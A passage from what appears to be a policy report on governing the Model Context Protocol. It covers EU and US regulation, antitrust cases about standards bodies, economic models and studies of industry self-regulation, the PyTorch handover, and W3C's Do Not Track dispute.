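OpenSSF's date fits the law better. Article 14, which takes effect early, places the reporting duty on manufacturers. Stewards have to report only because Article 24 extends parts of that duty to them, and Article 24 takes effect with most of the law in December 2027. On this reading, MCP's steward has no CRA duty in force yet. It also couldn't easily have started reporting voluntarily, because, as OpenSSF pointed out, the platform launched without its voluntary reporting function.

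### Pressure from the companies that use the code

The manufacturers' duties may do more for MCP's security than the steward's. From December 2027, a company that sells an assistant in the EU will have to exercise due diligence on its components, including free ones such as MCP's SDKs. The European Union suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, searching for it in vulnerability databases and running additional tests. If the company finds a flaw, it has to fix the flaw in its own product, tell whoever maintains the component and, where applicable, share the fix. Companies that depend on the SDKs will therefore have a legal reason to want them maintained well, and they could be fined if their own products fall short.

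The CRA also lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, and manufacturers or public bodies could pay for these attestations. A foundation could show one to cautious customers as evidence of its software's security. No such scheme existed by mid-September 2026, according to Fermigier.

Two large gaps would remain even with every provision in force. First, the CRA treats a cloud service as part of a product only if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. In the calendar example, the assistant on the user's laptop is a product, but the calendar server, which a different company runs on the web, would often fall outside the CRA. A different EU directive covers the security of medium-sized and large cloud providers. Second, the CRA covers only cybersecurity. If the assistant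 cancels the wrong meeting because the model misread a request, with no attacker and no exploitable flaw, neither the steward nor the manufacturer has anything to report under the CRA.

### American guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an associate member of AAIF, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards for agents, encourage open-source protocols and advance research on agent security and identity. In its early work, NIST consulted the public on how to secure agents against attack, and its cybersecurity centre circulated a concept paper on how an agent should prove its identity and permissions.

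NIST isn't a regulator, and its initiative addresses the whole industry without binding any of it. Its documents can become binding when others adopt them. Federal agencies must follow certain NIST security standards, for instance, and a purchasing department can write one into a contract. If NIST recommended signed tool lists, the hospital engineer from the earlier example would have a much better argument for the proposal, but MCP's core maintainers could still turn it down.

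The National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP in May 2026. The agency's defensive work mainly serves the operators of national security systems, the Defense Department and its contractors, so its advice applies more to how MCP is deployed than to the text of the protocol. The guidance is not binding. A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA the power to issue binding directives, but only to government agencies that run national security systems. Such a directive could forbid an agency to use an insecure MCP server without obliging AAIF to act.

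American courts occasionally hold a private body responsible for a weak standard after someone is hurt. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. The association had opposed screening donors with a substitute test that would have caught some infected blood. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed the patient a duty of care because blood banks and governments relied so heavily on its standards. The court upheld a verdict that assigned the association 30% of the fault. Other courts have refused to impose that duty on bodies that publish voluntary standards and don't control who follows them. AAIF looks more like those bodies than like the blood banks' association, which inspected and accredited its members.

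### The boiler code: *ASME v. Hydrolevel*

Much of the American competition law that applies to foundations comes from a dispute over boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, wrote a safety code for boilers and pressure vessels that most American states had adopted as law. One paragraph required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, since a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In the 1960s a small competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one that included a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

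John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. McDonnell & Miller then wrote to ASME to ask whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as the procedures allowed, and he prepared the answer, warning that a delay gave no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. ASME sent it on its own stationery over a staff member's signature. But the code did not prohibit delays, and a device with one could comply if it was positioned high enough.

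McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the safety code. By the time Hydrolevel found out and complained, James had become chairman of the subcommittee, and he helped draft ASME's second reply. ASME conceded in that reply that the code didn't forbid a delay, but Hydrolevel still had trouble selling its device. Hydrolevel sued, and the other defendants settled, leaving ASME as the only remaining defendant.

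ASME argued that it had gained nothing from the scheme and had never approved it. In 1982 the Supreme Court still held ASME liable, by six votes to three, because the subcommittee's officers had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to speak for ASME. Justice Blackmun, for the majority, reasoned that an organisation facing liability would have a strong incentive to stop its officers from abusing its reputation. Justice Powell, dissenting, objected to imposing treble damages on a non-profit that had not meant to harm anyone.

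The same thing could happen in MCP. A company that sells agent security tools might ask whether a rival's server, which groups several actions under one approval, meets the specification's consent requirement. If a maintainer employed by that company replied in the project's name that it didn't, the company's sales staff could use the reply against the rival, even if the project had made no formal decision and the host foundation didn't know about it.

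### The electrical code: *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*

*Hydrolevel* involved a few insiders who misused an interpretation, while *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) involved a company that bought a vote. The National Fire Protection Association, another non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law with little change. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside walls. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper and easier to install, and in 1980 it proposed that the code approve it too. Critics feared that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings.

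A professional panel of the association accepted the proposal, and it went to a vote of the members at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, spending more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. The recruits included employees, sales agents and relatives of employees. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them.

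A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which the law tripled. Allied Tube argued that it was immune, because Americans may lobby the government for a law even when their motive is to hurt a competitor, and the code was on its way to becoming law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two, because the association was a private body with no authority from any legislature, and companies with a financial interest made its decisions. Complying with the association's rules was no defence either, since an association can't excuse its members' conduct by adopting rules that lack adequate safeguards.

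Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Allied Tube could have presented scientific evidence about toxic fumes to a nonpartisan body and argued it as vigorously as it liked. Justice White warned in dissent that the fear of lawsuits would still discourage companies from helping to write safety codes at all, although they often have the relevant expertise.

Nobody could pack a vote on MCP's specification in this way by recruiting new members, because joining AAIF doesn't give them a vote on it. But this concentrates the risk in a few people whose employers sell competing products. A2A is vulnerable at poorly attended meetings, where three companies can be enough to carry a vote.

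### A safety rule that could withstand a lawsuit

Courts have generally left associations free to criticise a product if buyers can ignore the criticism. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer complained that an oil-industry association had been slow to certify its new type of pump rod. A federal appeals court found no violation, since oil companies could still buy the rods without the association's mark. A year later, in *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology*, Judge Easterbrook wrote for another appeals court that antitrust law "does not compel your competitor to praise your product". The court ruled for an eye doctors' academy that had called a new operation "experimental" but hadn't stopped anyone from performing it.

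The legal risk rises when companies act together on a foundation's verdict. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas-industry association refused to give a heater its seal of approval, and utilities that belonged to the association then allegedly refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer's case to proceed. AAIF could therefore publish a warning about an insecure MCP server with modest legal risk if its evidence was sound. The risk would be far greater if the companies on its board agreed that none of their assistants would connect to that server, even if the warning was justified.

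If AAIF wanted MCP to adopt the hospital engineer's rule that servers must sign their lists of tools, these decisions suggest how to prepare it. The maintainers would describe the attack they wanted to stop, publish tests showing that it works, and invite objections from suppliers who would have to change their servers. They would require a result, such as that the client can detect any change to the list, so that a company using a different technique could also comply. Anyone who sold signing services would disclose that interest and not vote. A group, not one person, would issue written interpretations, and a supplier whose server failed to meet the requirement could appeal to people who didn't compete with it.

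MCP already has the written proposals and the recorded reasons. It has no conflict-of-interest rule for votes on the specification and no way to appeal a lead maintainer's veto.

Closing those gaps could reduce what a foundation pays if it loses an antitrust case. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a qualifying American standards body that notifies the authorities pays only actual damages, instead of triple. Its procedures must include openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. AAIF's purchased board seats and MCP's unreviewable veto would make it hard to claim that their procedures meet all five requirements. The protection covers only the organisation, so a member company that manipulated a vote would still face triple damages.

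The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors offer a similar safe harbour. An agreement on a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is available on fair terms. MCP's open licence easily meets the last condition. A mandatory safety rule would fall outside the safe harbour. It may still be lawful, but the foundation would have to justify its effects on competition.

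### How far boilers and conduit resemble agents

The boiler and electrical codes had the force of law in many places, so a bad verdict was very hard for a supplier to escape. A company that disagrees with MCP's maintainers can carry on under the open licence, and losing a trademark or certificate would hurt it only as much as customers cared. But Indian Head's damages came from customers avoiding a product that lacked the code's approval, not from governments adopting the code. If the most popular assistants all refused servers that failed an AAIF test, a supplier could be harmed in the same way even though no law required the test.

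Both cases also involved companies that manipulated a safety process. Neither decision penalised an association for honestly adopting a strict rule, so a foundation that cites them as a reason to avoid safety rules altogether is exaggerating. Still, a cautious lawyer at AAIF has more reason to worry about a strong rule than a missing one. A supplier that loses sales to an unfair rule knows who harmed it and can sue for three times its losses. A patient whose records leak because MCP never required signatures would have to persuade a court to follow the blood-bank case, and would probably fail.

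Good intentions also have limits as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price because, they argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. A requirement to sign tool lists changes how companies compete without stopping them from competing. But if the agent makers on AAIF's board agreed to delay a risky kind of agent until they understood it better, they would be agreeing to compete less, and they couldn't justify that on safety grounds alone.

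## What theory predicts and statistics show when rivals write shared rules

Rivals can adopt a well-founded safety rule together without breaking competition law, but they may have commercial reasons not to. Each company saves money by leaving the precautions to the others. If the harm falls mostly on people outside the group, it may be that none of the companies wants the rule.

Four studies examined comparable arrangements in practice, but only one measured harm. It found that a chemical-industry code without penalties didn't make its members cut toxic emissions faster than other firms. The other three looked at how long internet standards took, who contributed code to an AI project after its owner gave it away, and why companies give projects away.

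### Eight companies and one safety control

Suppose eight companies make AI agents, as many as the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has Platinum members. Each can add a control that costs it $6 million and prevents $10 million of harm. The eight share this harm equally, because an accident with one company's agent frightens customers away from all of them. Each control therefore saves every company $1.25 million, whichever company adds it.

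| What happens | One company's result if the eight bear all the harm | Its result if outsiders bear half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds the control | 0 | 0 |
| It alone adds the control | 1.25 − 6 = −4.75 | 0.625 − 6 = −5.375 |
| All eight add it | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| The other seven add it and this company doesn't | 8.75 | 4.375 |

When the companies bear all the harm, they face a free-rider problem. Each of the eight would gain 4 if all of them adopted the rule, so all would vote for it. But a company that drops out while the others comply gets 8.75, which is 4.75 more than it gets by complying. Without enforcement, each would break the rule. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed 4.75, or 9.5 if inspectors catch only half the offenders.

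Now suppose half the harm falls on outsiders, such as patients whose records an agent leaks. If all eight companies adopt the control, they pay 48 in total and prevent harm worth 80, but only 40 of that harm would have fallen on them. Adoption is still well worth it for society as a whole, but it leaves each company worse off by 1. A penalty above 5.375 would make every company comply, but none of them has a reason to vote for it.

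More generally, let *c* be the cost of the control, *b* the harm it prevents, *N* the number of companies and *s* the share of the harm that outsiders would have borne. A company acts alone only if (1 − *s*)*b*/*N* > *c*. The group wants a binding rule if (1 − *s*)*b* > *c*, which in this example no longer holds once outsiders bear more than 40% of the harm.

Inspections and penalties can stop free riding, but they can't make companies want a rule that mainly protects other people. To get such a rule, outsiders need a law, a vote, a right to compensation or the means to pay. If they paid each company 2 to accept the rule, each company would gain 1 overall and the outsiders would still be 24 better off. A hospital might do this by paying its supplier more for a safer product. Its patients are too scattered to do the same, and most don't know which protocol carries their records.

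Companies have some reasons to behave better that the example leaves out. They deal with one another repeatedly, customers may reward the careful ones, and engineers often dislike shipping something unsafe. The chemical industry tested how far such pressures can replace penalties.

### The chemical industry's code

In the 1980s the American public lost confidence in chemical companies, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with an unfavourable view of the industry grew from 40% to 58%. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so careful firms suffered for the failings of others. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

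Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but didn't set targets for the results. For example, they required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but it hadn't expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

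*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested two opposing predictions about this arrangement. One was that members would improve even without penalties, because they would shame laggards, absorb new values and learn from better firms. The other was that poor performers would join for the good name and then do little. Economists call the attraction of poor performers adverse selection, and members' reduced effort after joining moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names both, along with free riding, as the main challenges for such schemes.

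King and Lenox had unusually good data because American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They used reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility its size in the same industry.

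Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. So were larger firms and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members reduced their emissions, measured relative to similar facilities, more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between firms. But this test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. The results are good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

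There are other reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation between firms and left out worker accidents and emergency planning, which the codes also addressed. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by turning public attention to the firms outside it.

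Their explanation for the poor result fits the version of the example in which outsiders bear much of the harm. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so they have a direct interest in restraint. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, which a trade association can protect by improving public perceptions without reducing the pollution. AAIF's members are in a similar position when an agent harms somebody who isn't their customer. The foundation also asks new projects for security practices without defining them, which leaves as much latitude as the chemical codes did.

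King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute had far fewer members, who hardly competed, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can see what a company is doing and have no stake in hiding it.

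Responsible Care is the most relevant of the four cases for safety, because the researchers measured something that hurts people. But it is a single programme in a different industry, and the study covers only its early years, before any third-party certification. A similar study of agents would need a record of harm at both careful and careless companies, and a foundation's counts of members or downloads don't include that.

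### Shopping for a friendly certifier

A company that owns a technology can also choose who judges it. The standard economic account of that choice is Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In the model, an owner who needs to convince users that a technology is worth adopting asks a "more or less independent" certifier to approve it. The certifier could be a standards body, a scientific journal or anyone else whose opinion users trust.

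Lerner and Tirole model this as a three-stage game. The owner picks a certifier, the certifier examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it, and users decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the owner's interests compared with the quality users receive. An endorsement from a certifier that cares only about the owner is worthless, because users know it would endorse anything. A very strict certifier is persuasive but might refuse to endorse the technology. The owner therefore looks for the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

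Suppose a company has built a connector between agents and hospital records. Its value to a hospital, after subtracting any harm it causes, is equally likely to be anything from −6 to 4. The hospital can't measure this value itself but knows how strict each certifier is.

| Certifier's rule | Chance of approval | Average value of what it approves | Does the hospital adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | −1 | No |
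| Reject anything below −3 | 70% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reject anything below 0 | 40% | 2 | Yes |

The owner chooses the certifier that rejects any connector below −3. The hospital is right to trust the certifier's approval because it gains on average by doing so, but three in seven of the approved connectors would leave the hospital worse off.

The result changes if the technology is more promising to begin with. If its value ranges from −4 to 6, the average is 1 even when the certifier approves everything, so the owner can choose the most lenient certifier. A lenient certifier can therefore be a sign that the technology is good enough not to need a strict one. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found this pattern in real standards bodies, where those more oriented towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions and tended to attract better standards.

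MCP was already very widely used when Anthropic gave it away, so developers didn't need a strict reviewer to confirm that it was useful. They needed assurance that Anthropic wouldn't use its ownership against them, and a neutral foundation could provide that without assessing safety. On this account, Anthropic's choice of a host that asks few questions about safety is very little evidence of whether MCP is safe. The danger is that hospitals and banks will also take the foundation's name as an assurance of safety.

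Strict rules for certifiers may not help. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation lowers social welfare when a standard is attractive. They also find that an owner with few certifiers to choose from has to concede more to users than it would like. In their basic model, however, the people who decide whether to adopt a technology also live with the results. If a hospital adopts the connector and its patients bear the harm, even a well-informed hospital may accept a certifier that is too lenient for the patients.

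### Commercial interests and slow committees

Once a technology has reached a committee, companies may fight over what goes into the standard. The best evidence on how much time this adds comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) studies the IETF during the 1990s, when it changed from a meeting place for academic and government researchers into an important commercial forum.

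Simcoe begins with a bargaining model in which each committee member backs a proposal and only one proposal can become the standard. In each round, members may improve their proposals, and whoever has the best one offers a deal, which passes only if all the others accept it. Everyone benefits from a better standard, but the winner also gets a private advantage, such as not having to redesign its product. To win the others' agreement, it can offer concessions, such as a technical compromise or a cheaper patent licence.

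Some delay is useful in this model because the proposals get better. Delay becomes wasteful when winning brings a private advantage and concessions are inefficient. If the winner has to give up 10 to make a concession worth only 5 to the recipient, it won't fully compensate its rivals for losing. The rivals then hold out for their own technology even after somebody has produced a good enough one.

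To test this, Simcoe collected 2,601 draft documents from 249 IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that came from the private sector. One group received competing proposals from Microsoft and AOL while the companies were fighting over instant messaging. To separate such conflict from ordinary causes of delay, like a difficult subject or a slow chair, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards as a comparison. These go through the same process and often come from the same groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

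Standards took an average of 774 days to reach consensus, and the other published documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard's time to consensus, relative to the other documents. The private-sector share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight months of extra deliberation. The 7.8-day estimate fell to 5.4 when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he corrected for the possibility that controversial standards ended up among the other documents.

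Outsiders seem to have had a harder time. The gap between standards and other documents was about five months larger for drafts with an academic or non-profit author, though this difference shrank to about three months and lost statistical significance in the comparison within working groups. Simcoe attributes it to large vendors' ability to trade favours across several standards, while a university researcher who cares about one standard has little to offer in return. If the result is right, the hospital engineer who wants MCP servers to sign their lists of tools would be at a disadvantage even in a committee with no membership fees.

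These findings mainly concern speed. Simcoe didn't measure whether the slower standards were safer, and he points out that users may even benefit from a delay if it makes the transition smoother. In a separate estimate for the IETF's security groups, each point of private-sector participation added 6.5 days, but the standard error was 6.6, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether commercial conflict slowed security work.

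Either of MCP's lead maintainers can settle an argument, so the project can avoid long ones. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, gives this arrangement some theoretical support. It models a committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, and finds that a neutral person who breaks deadlocks can improve on this process. But the person in the model has no stake in the outcome, and both of MCP's lead maintainers work for Anthropic. If signatures made work for a competitor but not for Anthropic, the competitor could reasonably doubt that a maintainer's decision about them was neutral.

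Simcoe's work also suggests which safety controls a protocol can enforce by itself. A compatibility standard is hard to agree on but largely self-enforcing afterwards, because a product that departs from it can't connect to the others. Signed tool lists could work this way if the popular assistants refused unsigned ones, since a supplier that didn't sign would lose its connections without anyone having to inspect or fine it. The dialogue that asks a user's permission before a tool runs is different, because an assistant that skips it still connects. Someone would probably have to inspect for that, as with a chemical company that quietly pollutes.

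### PyTorch after Meta gave it up

Supporters of neutral foundations often argue that outsiders will do more for a project once no single company controls it. More contributors could make software safer if some of them look for flaws. The closest test of the supporters' claim in AI is PyTorch, a framework for building and training AI models. Meta handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised to keep investing in PyTorch.

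In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) recorded the monthly code changes of 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. PyTorch was open source both before and after the handover, so users kept the same rights to copy and modify it, but the handover changed who could decide its future.

Yue and Nagle expected this to matter most to chip makers because of the hold-up problem. A chip maker has to write specialised code to make PyTorch run well on its hardware. While Meta was in charge, it could have dropped support for that hardware and wasted the chip maker's work. A company that built an application with PyTorch ran less risk, since it relied on the same interface as everyone else, which Meta was unlikely to change much.

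The data largely support this. The study's regression coefficients imply that a contributor from a chip maker had about a 10% chance of changing any code in a given month before the transition and about a 20% chance afterwards. For contributors from other outside companies, the chance fell from 12% to 11%. Chip makers showed no similar increase in TensorFlow, a competing framework from Google, so the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably doesn't explain the difference.

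Total activity didn't increase, because Meta's employees did less. They had made over 70% of all code changes, and several of the more active ones left the project shortly before the announcement. The rise after the handover wasn't statistically significant for outside companies as a group. Having a seat on the new foundation's first board didn't raise a company's contributions. The increase came from chip makers without a seat, while contributors from chip makers on the board became less active.

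Meta also kept more control in practice than the announcement might suggest. Yue and Nagle note that in July 2024, almost two years after the handover, only Meta employees could complete the final step of adding a change to PyTorch's code. The company ran its products directly from the newest version, which tied the public project to its internal systems. A few companies have also dominated projects at other foundations. Research reviewed in Osborne's *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that about 10% of companies made 80% of the code changes in OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing projects.

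The PyTorch study provides evidence about participation but little evidence about safety. It counts all code changes equally, so a repaired vulnerability counts the same as a minor adjustment for a new chip. It also covers only one handover and has no comparison group of contributors whom the change clearly left unaffected. The Linux Foundation helps fund Nagle's laboratory, but this is less worrying because the study found no overall increase, which doesn't flatter foundations.

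For MCP, the companies most like the chip makers are those building products closely around the protocol, such as gateway makers. A neutral home might encourage these companies, some of which sell security, to invest more. A company that only wants its calendar to work with agents has less reason to do so. The larger risk is that the donor loses interest. If Anthropic followed Meta's example, the protocol could lose some of the core maintainers who know its weaknesses best. New contributors wouldn't necessarily replace them in the same areas. In PyTorch, outside companies tended to do less in the parts of the code where Meta did less.

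### Why companies donate AI software

Companies' reasons for donating software affect how much work they put in afterwards, and making the software safer is not usually one of those reasons. Osborne studied 43 donations to two Linux Foundation bodies between 2018 and 2022, using the companies' pitches and blog posts, a questionnaire and 12 interviews. In his account, companies give up sole control mostly in the hope of attracting outside developers, reducing their own costs and influencing the standards that their industry adopts.

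A company that wants free help and influence over standards has good reason to welcome a security researcher who finds a flaw, but less reason to welcome a requirement that makes the software harder to adopt. Osborne lists better security among the motives that earlier research attributes to companies working on open-source software, since many outside developers can find bugs that one firm would miss. Outside review helps most with flaws visible in the code, and much less with questions such as how far an agent should act without asking.

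In the questionnaire, 38% of respondents said developers had driven the decision to donate, and another 13% said it came from people who were both developers and managers, such as start-up founders. Some developers wanted to give back to the open-source community, and others hoped to improve their reputation or job prospects. Developers of Kedro, a tool for organising data projects, wanted to use communication software that their employer restricted. Help with tasks like marketing and finding contributors mattered to 87% of respondents, because many maintained the projects alongside other work.

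Only 16 people answered the questionnaire, all of them maintainers whose projects a foundation had accepted, and none worked on PyTorch. Osborne discloses that he was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, a role that probably made people more willing to talk to him. Maintainers who regretted a donation, or never managed to make one, might have given different answers.

One of the interviews points to an indirect benefit for safety. The creator of Ludwig, a tool for building AI models, donated it to a foundation because he was leaving a company that had reorganised and feared the project would die without him. Companies may keep running software for years after people stop fixing it. Because the foundation didn't depend on his employer, the donation made it more likely that someone would still be there to repair a flaw, although the foundation couldn't guarantee this.

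## How W3C handled disputes over privacy and security

W3C, the web standards body, has safeguards that MCP lacks. Anyone can formally object to a decision, specialists check drafts for privacy and security problems, and members can overturn a decision by vote. These safeguards did little for users in two long disputes. W3C spent more than seven years on a signal for asking websites not to track people, but too few sites adopted it. It also approved an interface for copy-protected video without protecting the researchers who look for flaws in such software. Both disputes were exceptionally bitter, so they help explain how a standards body can fall short, but they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

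### How a web standard gets approved

W3C's working groups write its standards, which it calls Recommendations. Each group's charter sets its task and closing date, and W3C's members review it before work begins. Members agree by contract to follow the procedure in W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023). Groups try to decide by consensus, which means a substantial number of participants support a proposal and nobody maintains an objection. If that fails, the chair can record a decision despite the dissent or, as a last resort, call a vote. Each organisation then has one vote, however many people it sends.

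A draft becomes a Candidate Recommendation once people outside the group have had a real chance to review it. To become a full Recommendation, it also needs the members' approval and evidence that developers can implement it. The outside reviewers include W3C's own specialists in security, privacy, accessibility and internationalisation. Dobbs (2024), W3C's chief executive, calls these areas "horizontals" because they affect every group's work. W3C's staff look for evidence of these reviews before letting a draft advance, but the rules don't define precisely how much review is enough or give the specialists a veto.

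Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal objection, even if they have no connection with a W3C member. The staff have up to 90 days to find a solution that satisfies the objector. If they can't, the case goes to a Council, made up of W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group. The members elect most of the people on both. The Council publishes its reasons, along with any minority opinion. If at least 5% of the members' representatives then support an appeal, the whole membership votes, and a small start-up's vote counts as much as Google's. W3C (2025) has since merged two of the final stages and made it harder to win an appeal when few members vote.

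The Council is fairly new, and during both disputes described below, formal objections went instead to W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web. In a review of early trials of the Council, W3C called the Director "the highest power" in such cases. His position resembled that of an MCP lead maintainer with a veto, except that W3C's members could appeal.

The hospital engineer who wants signed tool lists would have more rights under this system than in MCP. The engineer could object without first becoming a trusted contributor, and W3C would have to respond with reasons. Winning would still be difficult, because W3C expects objectors to supply their own evidence and warns that a vague complaint such as "this is bad for privacy" won't succeed. When the Council upholds an objection, it can suggest a remedy but not impose one.

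W3C's index of formal Council cases lists ten. The Council upheld one objection, about an interface for making devices vibrate, and overruled objections in five cases. In another three it unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation, and it left the last, about a group on advertising technology, to the chief executive. These outcomes don't necessarily mean that the Council favours companies over users. According to Le Hégaret (2025), one of the objections it overruled came from a member that had raised competition concerns about W3C's Privacy Principles. In 2025 W3C's *Process CG update* proposed that the two elected bodies shouldn't vote on objections to their own decisions.

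### The patent promise

W3C's members do accept one strong obligation. Under the patent policy W3C (2020) adopted, everyone who joins a working group must license, free of charge, any of their patents that a product can't avoid using if it follows the group's standard. The licence is open to anyone in the world and lasts as long as the patent, even if the company later leaves W3C. W3C (2025) has since issued a new version of the policy.

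A company can exclude a patent from this promise only by identifying it before a deadline. Under the 2020 policy, the deadline is usually 150 days after the first public draft, or 60 days after a later draft that makes another patent essential. A W3C member that doesn't join the working group makes no such promise.

If somebody discloses an essential patent that isn't available on these terms, W3C convenes an advisory group. The group can tell the developers to design around the patent or recommend that W3C abandon the work. CADE Project's *W3C clears path for continued work on Open Screen Application Protocol* reports that one such group, formed in September 2025, concluded that work on the protocol could continue.

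Companies have a good commercial reason to accept these terms, since each gets free use of its rivals' patents in return. But W3C can't use the patents to make companies behave well, because a patent owner may limit the licence to products that implement the standard but can't otherwise restrict the licensee's behaviour. For example, a browser maker couldn't lose its licence for selling its users' browsing histories.

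### Do Not Track

When a user turns on Do Not Track, the browser adds the header "DNT: 1" to each request. This tells the website, and any advertising company with content on the page, that the user prefers not to be tracked. A value of 0 means the user accepts tracking, and no header means the user hasn't chosen.

About a hundred people attended a W3C workshop on the idea in 2011, according to Doty's *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop*. That November, a working group published two drafts, one that defined the signal and one that tried to define what a site should do when it received one. infoDOCKET's *W3C Announces First Draft of Standard for Online Privacy* (2011) reported that the group included browser makers, content providers, advertisers and search engines.

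Advertisers joined W3C's Do Not Track talks partly because they feared regulation. *What Rules the Internet*, a study of W3C's privacy work that draws on emails and ten interviews, quotes Sid Stamm, a Mozilla engineer and early supporter of the proposal. Stamm recalled that the US Federal Trade Commission had more or less endorsed W3C's effort. Advertisers took this as a warning that the government would step in if they didn't reach an agreement with the engineers.

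#### What counts as tracking

The group spent much of its first two years arguing about what "tracking" meant. Some participants wanted the signal to cover the website a user chose to visit, while others wanted it to cover only the outside companies that collect data through that site's pages. They also disagreed about whether the signal should stop companies from collecting data or only from using it to personalise advertisements.

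A lot of money depended on the answers, because advertising companies earn more when they know what a person has been reading and buying, and many websites depend on that income. Privacy advocates thought the signal would be pointless if companies could keep building profiles and only stop showing ads based on them. In March 2012 the chairman of the European Union's data protection authorities told the group that users who turned on the signal should no longer be tracked at all. Lawyers and engineers in the group also disagreed about whether European law already required consent for a website's own cookies.

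The default setting was also disputed. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn on the signal by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that the signal would then reflect Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. The advertisers largely won. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final text on the signal, requires ordinary browsers to leave it off until the user makes a deliberate choice.

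#### The talks break down

In October 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, complained that W3C was equipped to resolve technical questions but not public policy ones. W3C soon brought in Peter Swire, a law professor with experience of privacy negotiations, as co-chair. Swire met the leaders of each of the alliance's member groups and gave the alliance's ideas a large part of the agenda at a February 2013 meeting (Swire, 2013). Consumer advocates complained that these ideas took up too much of the group's time.

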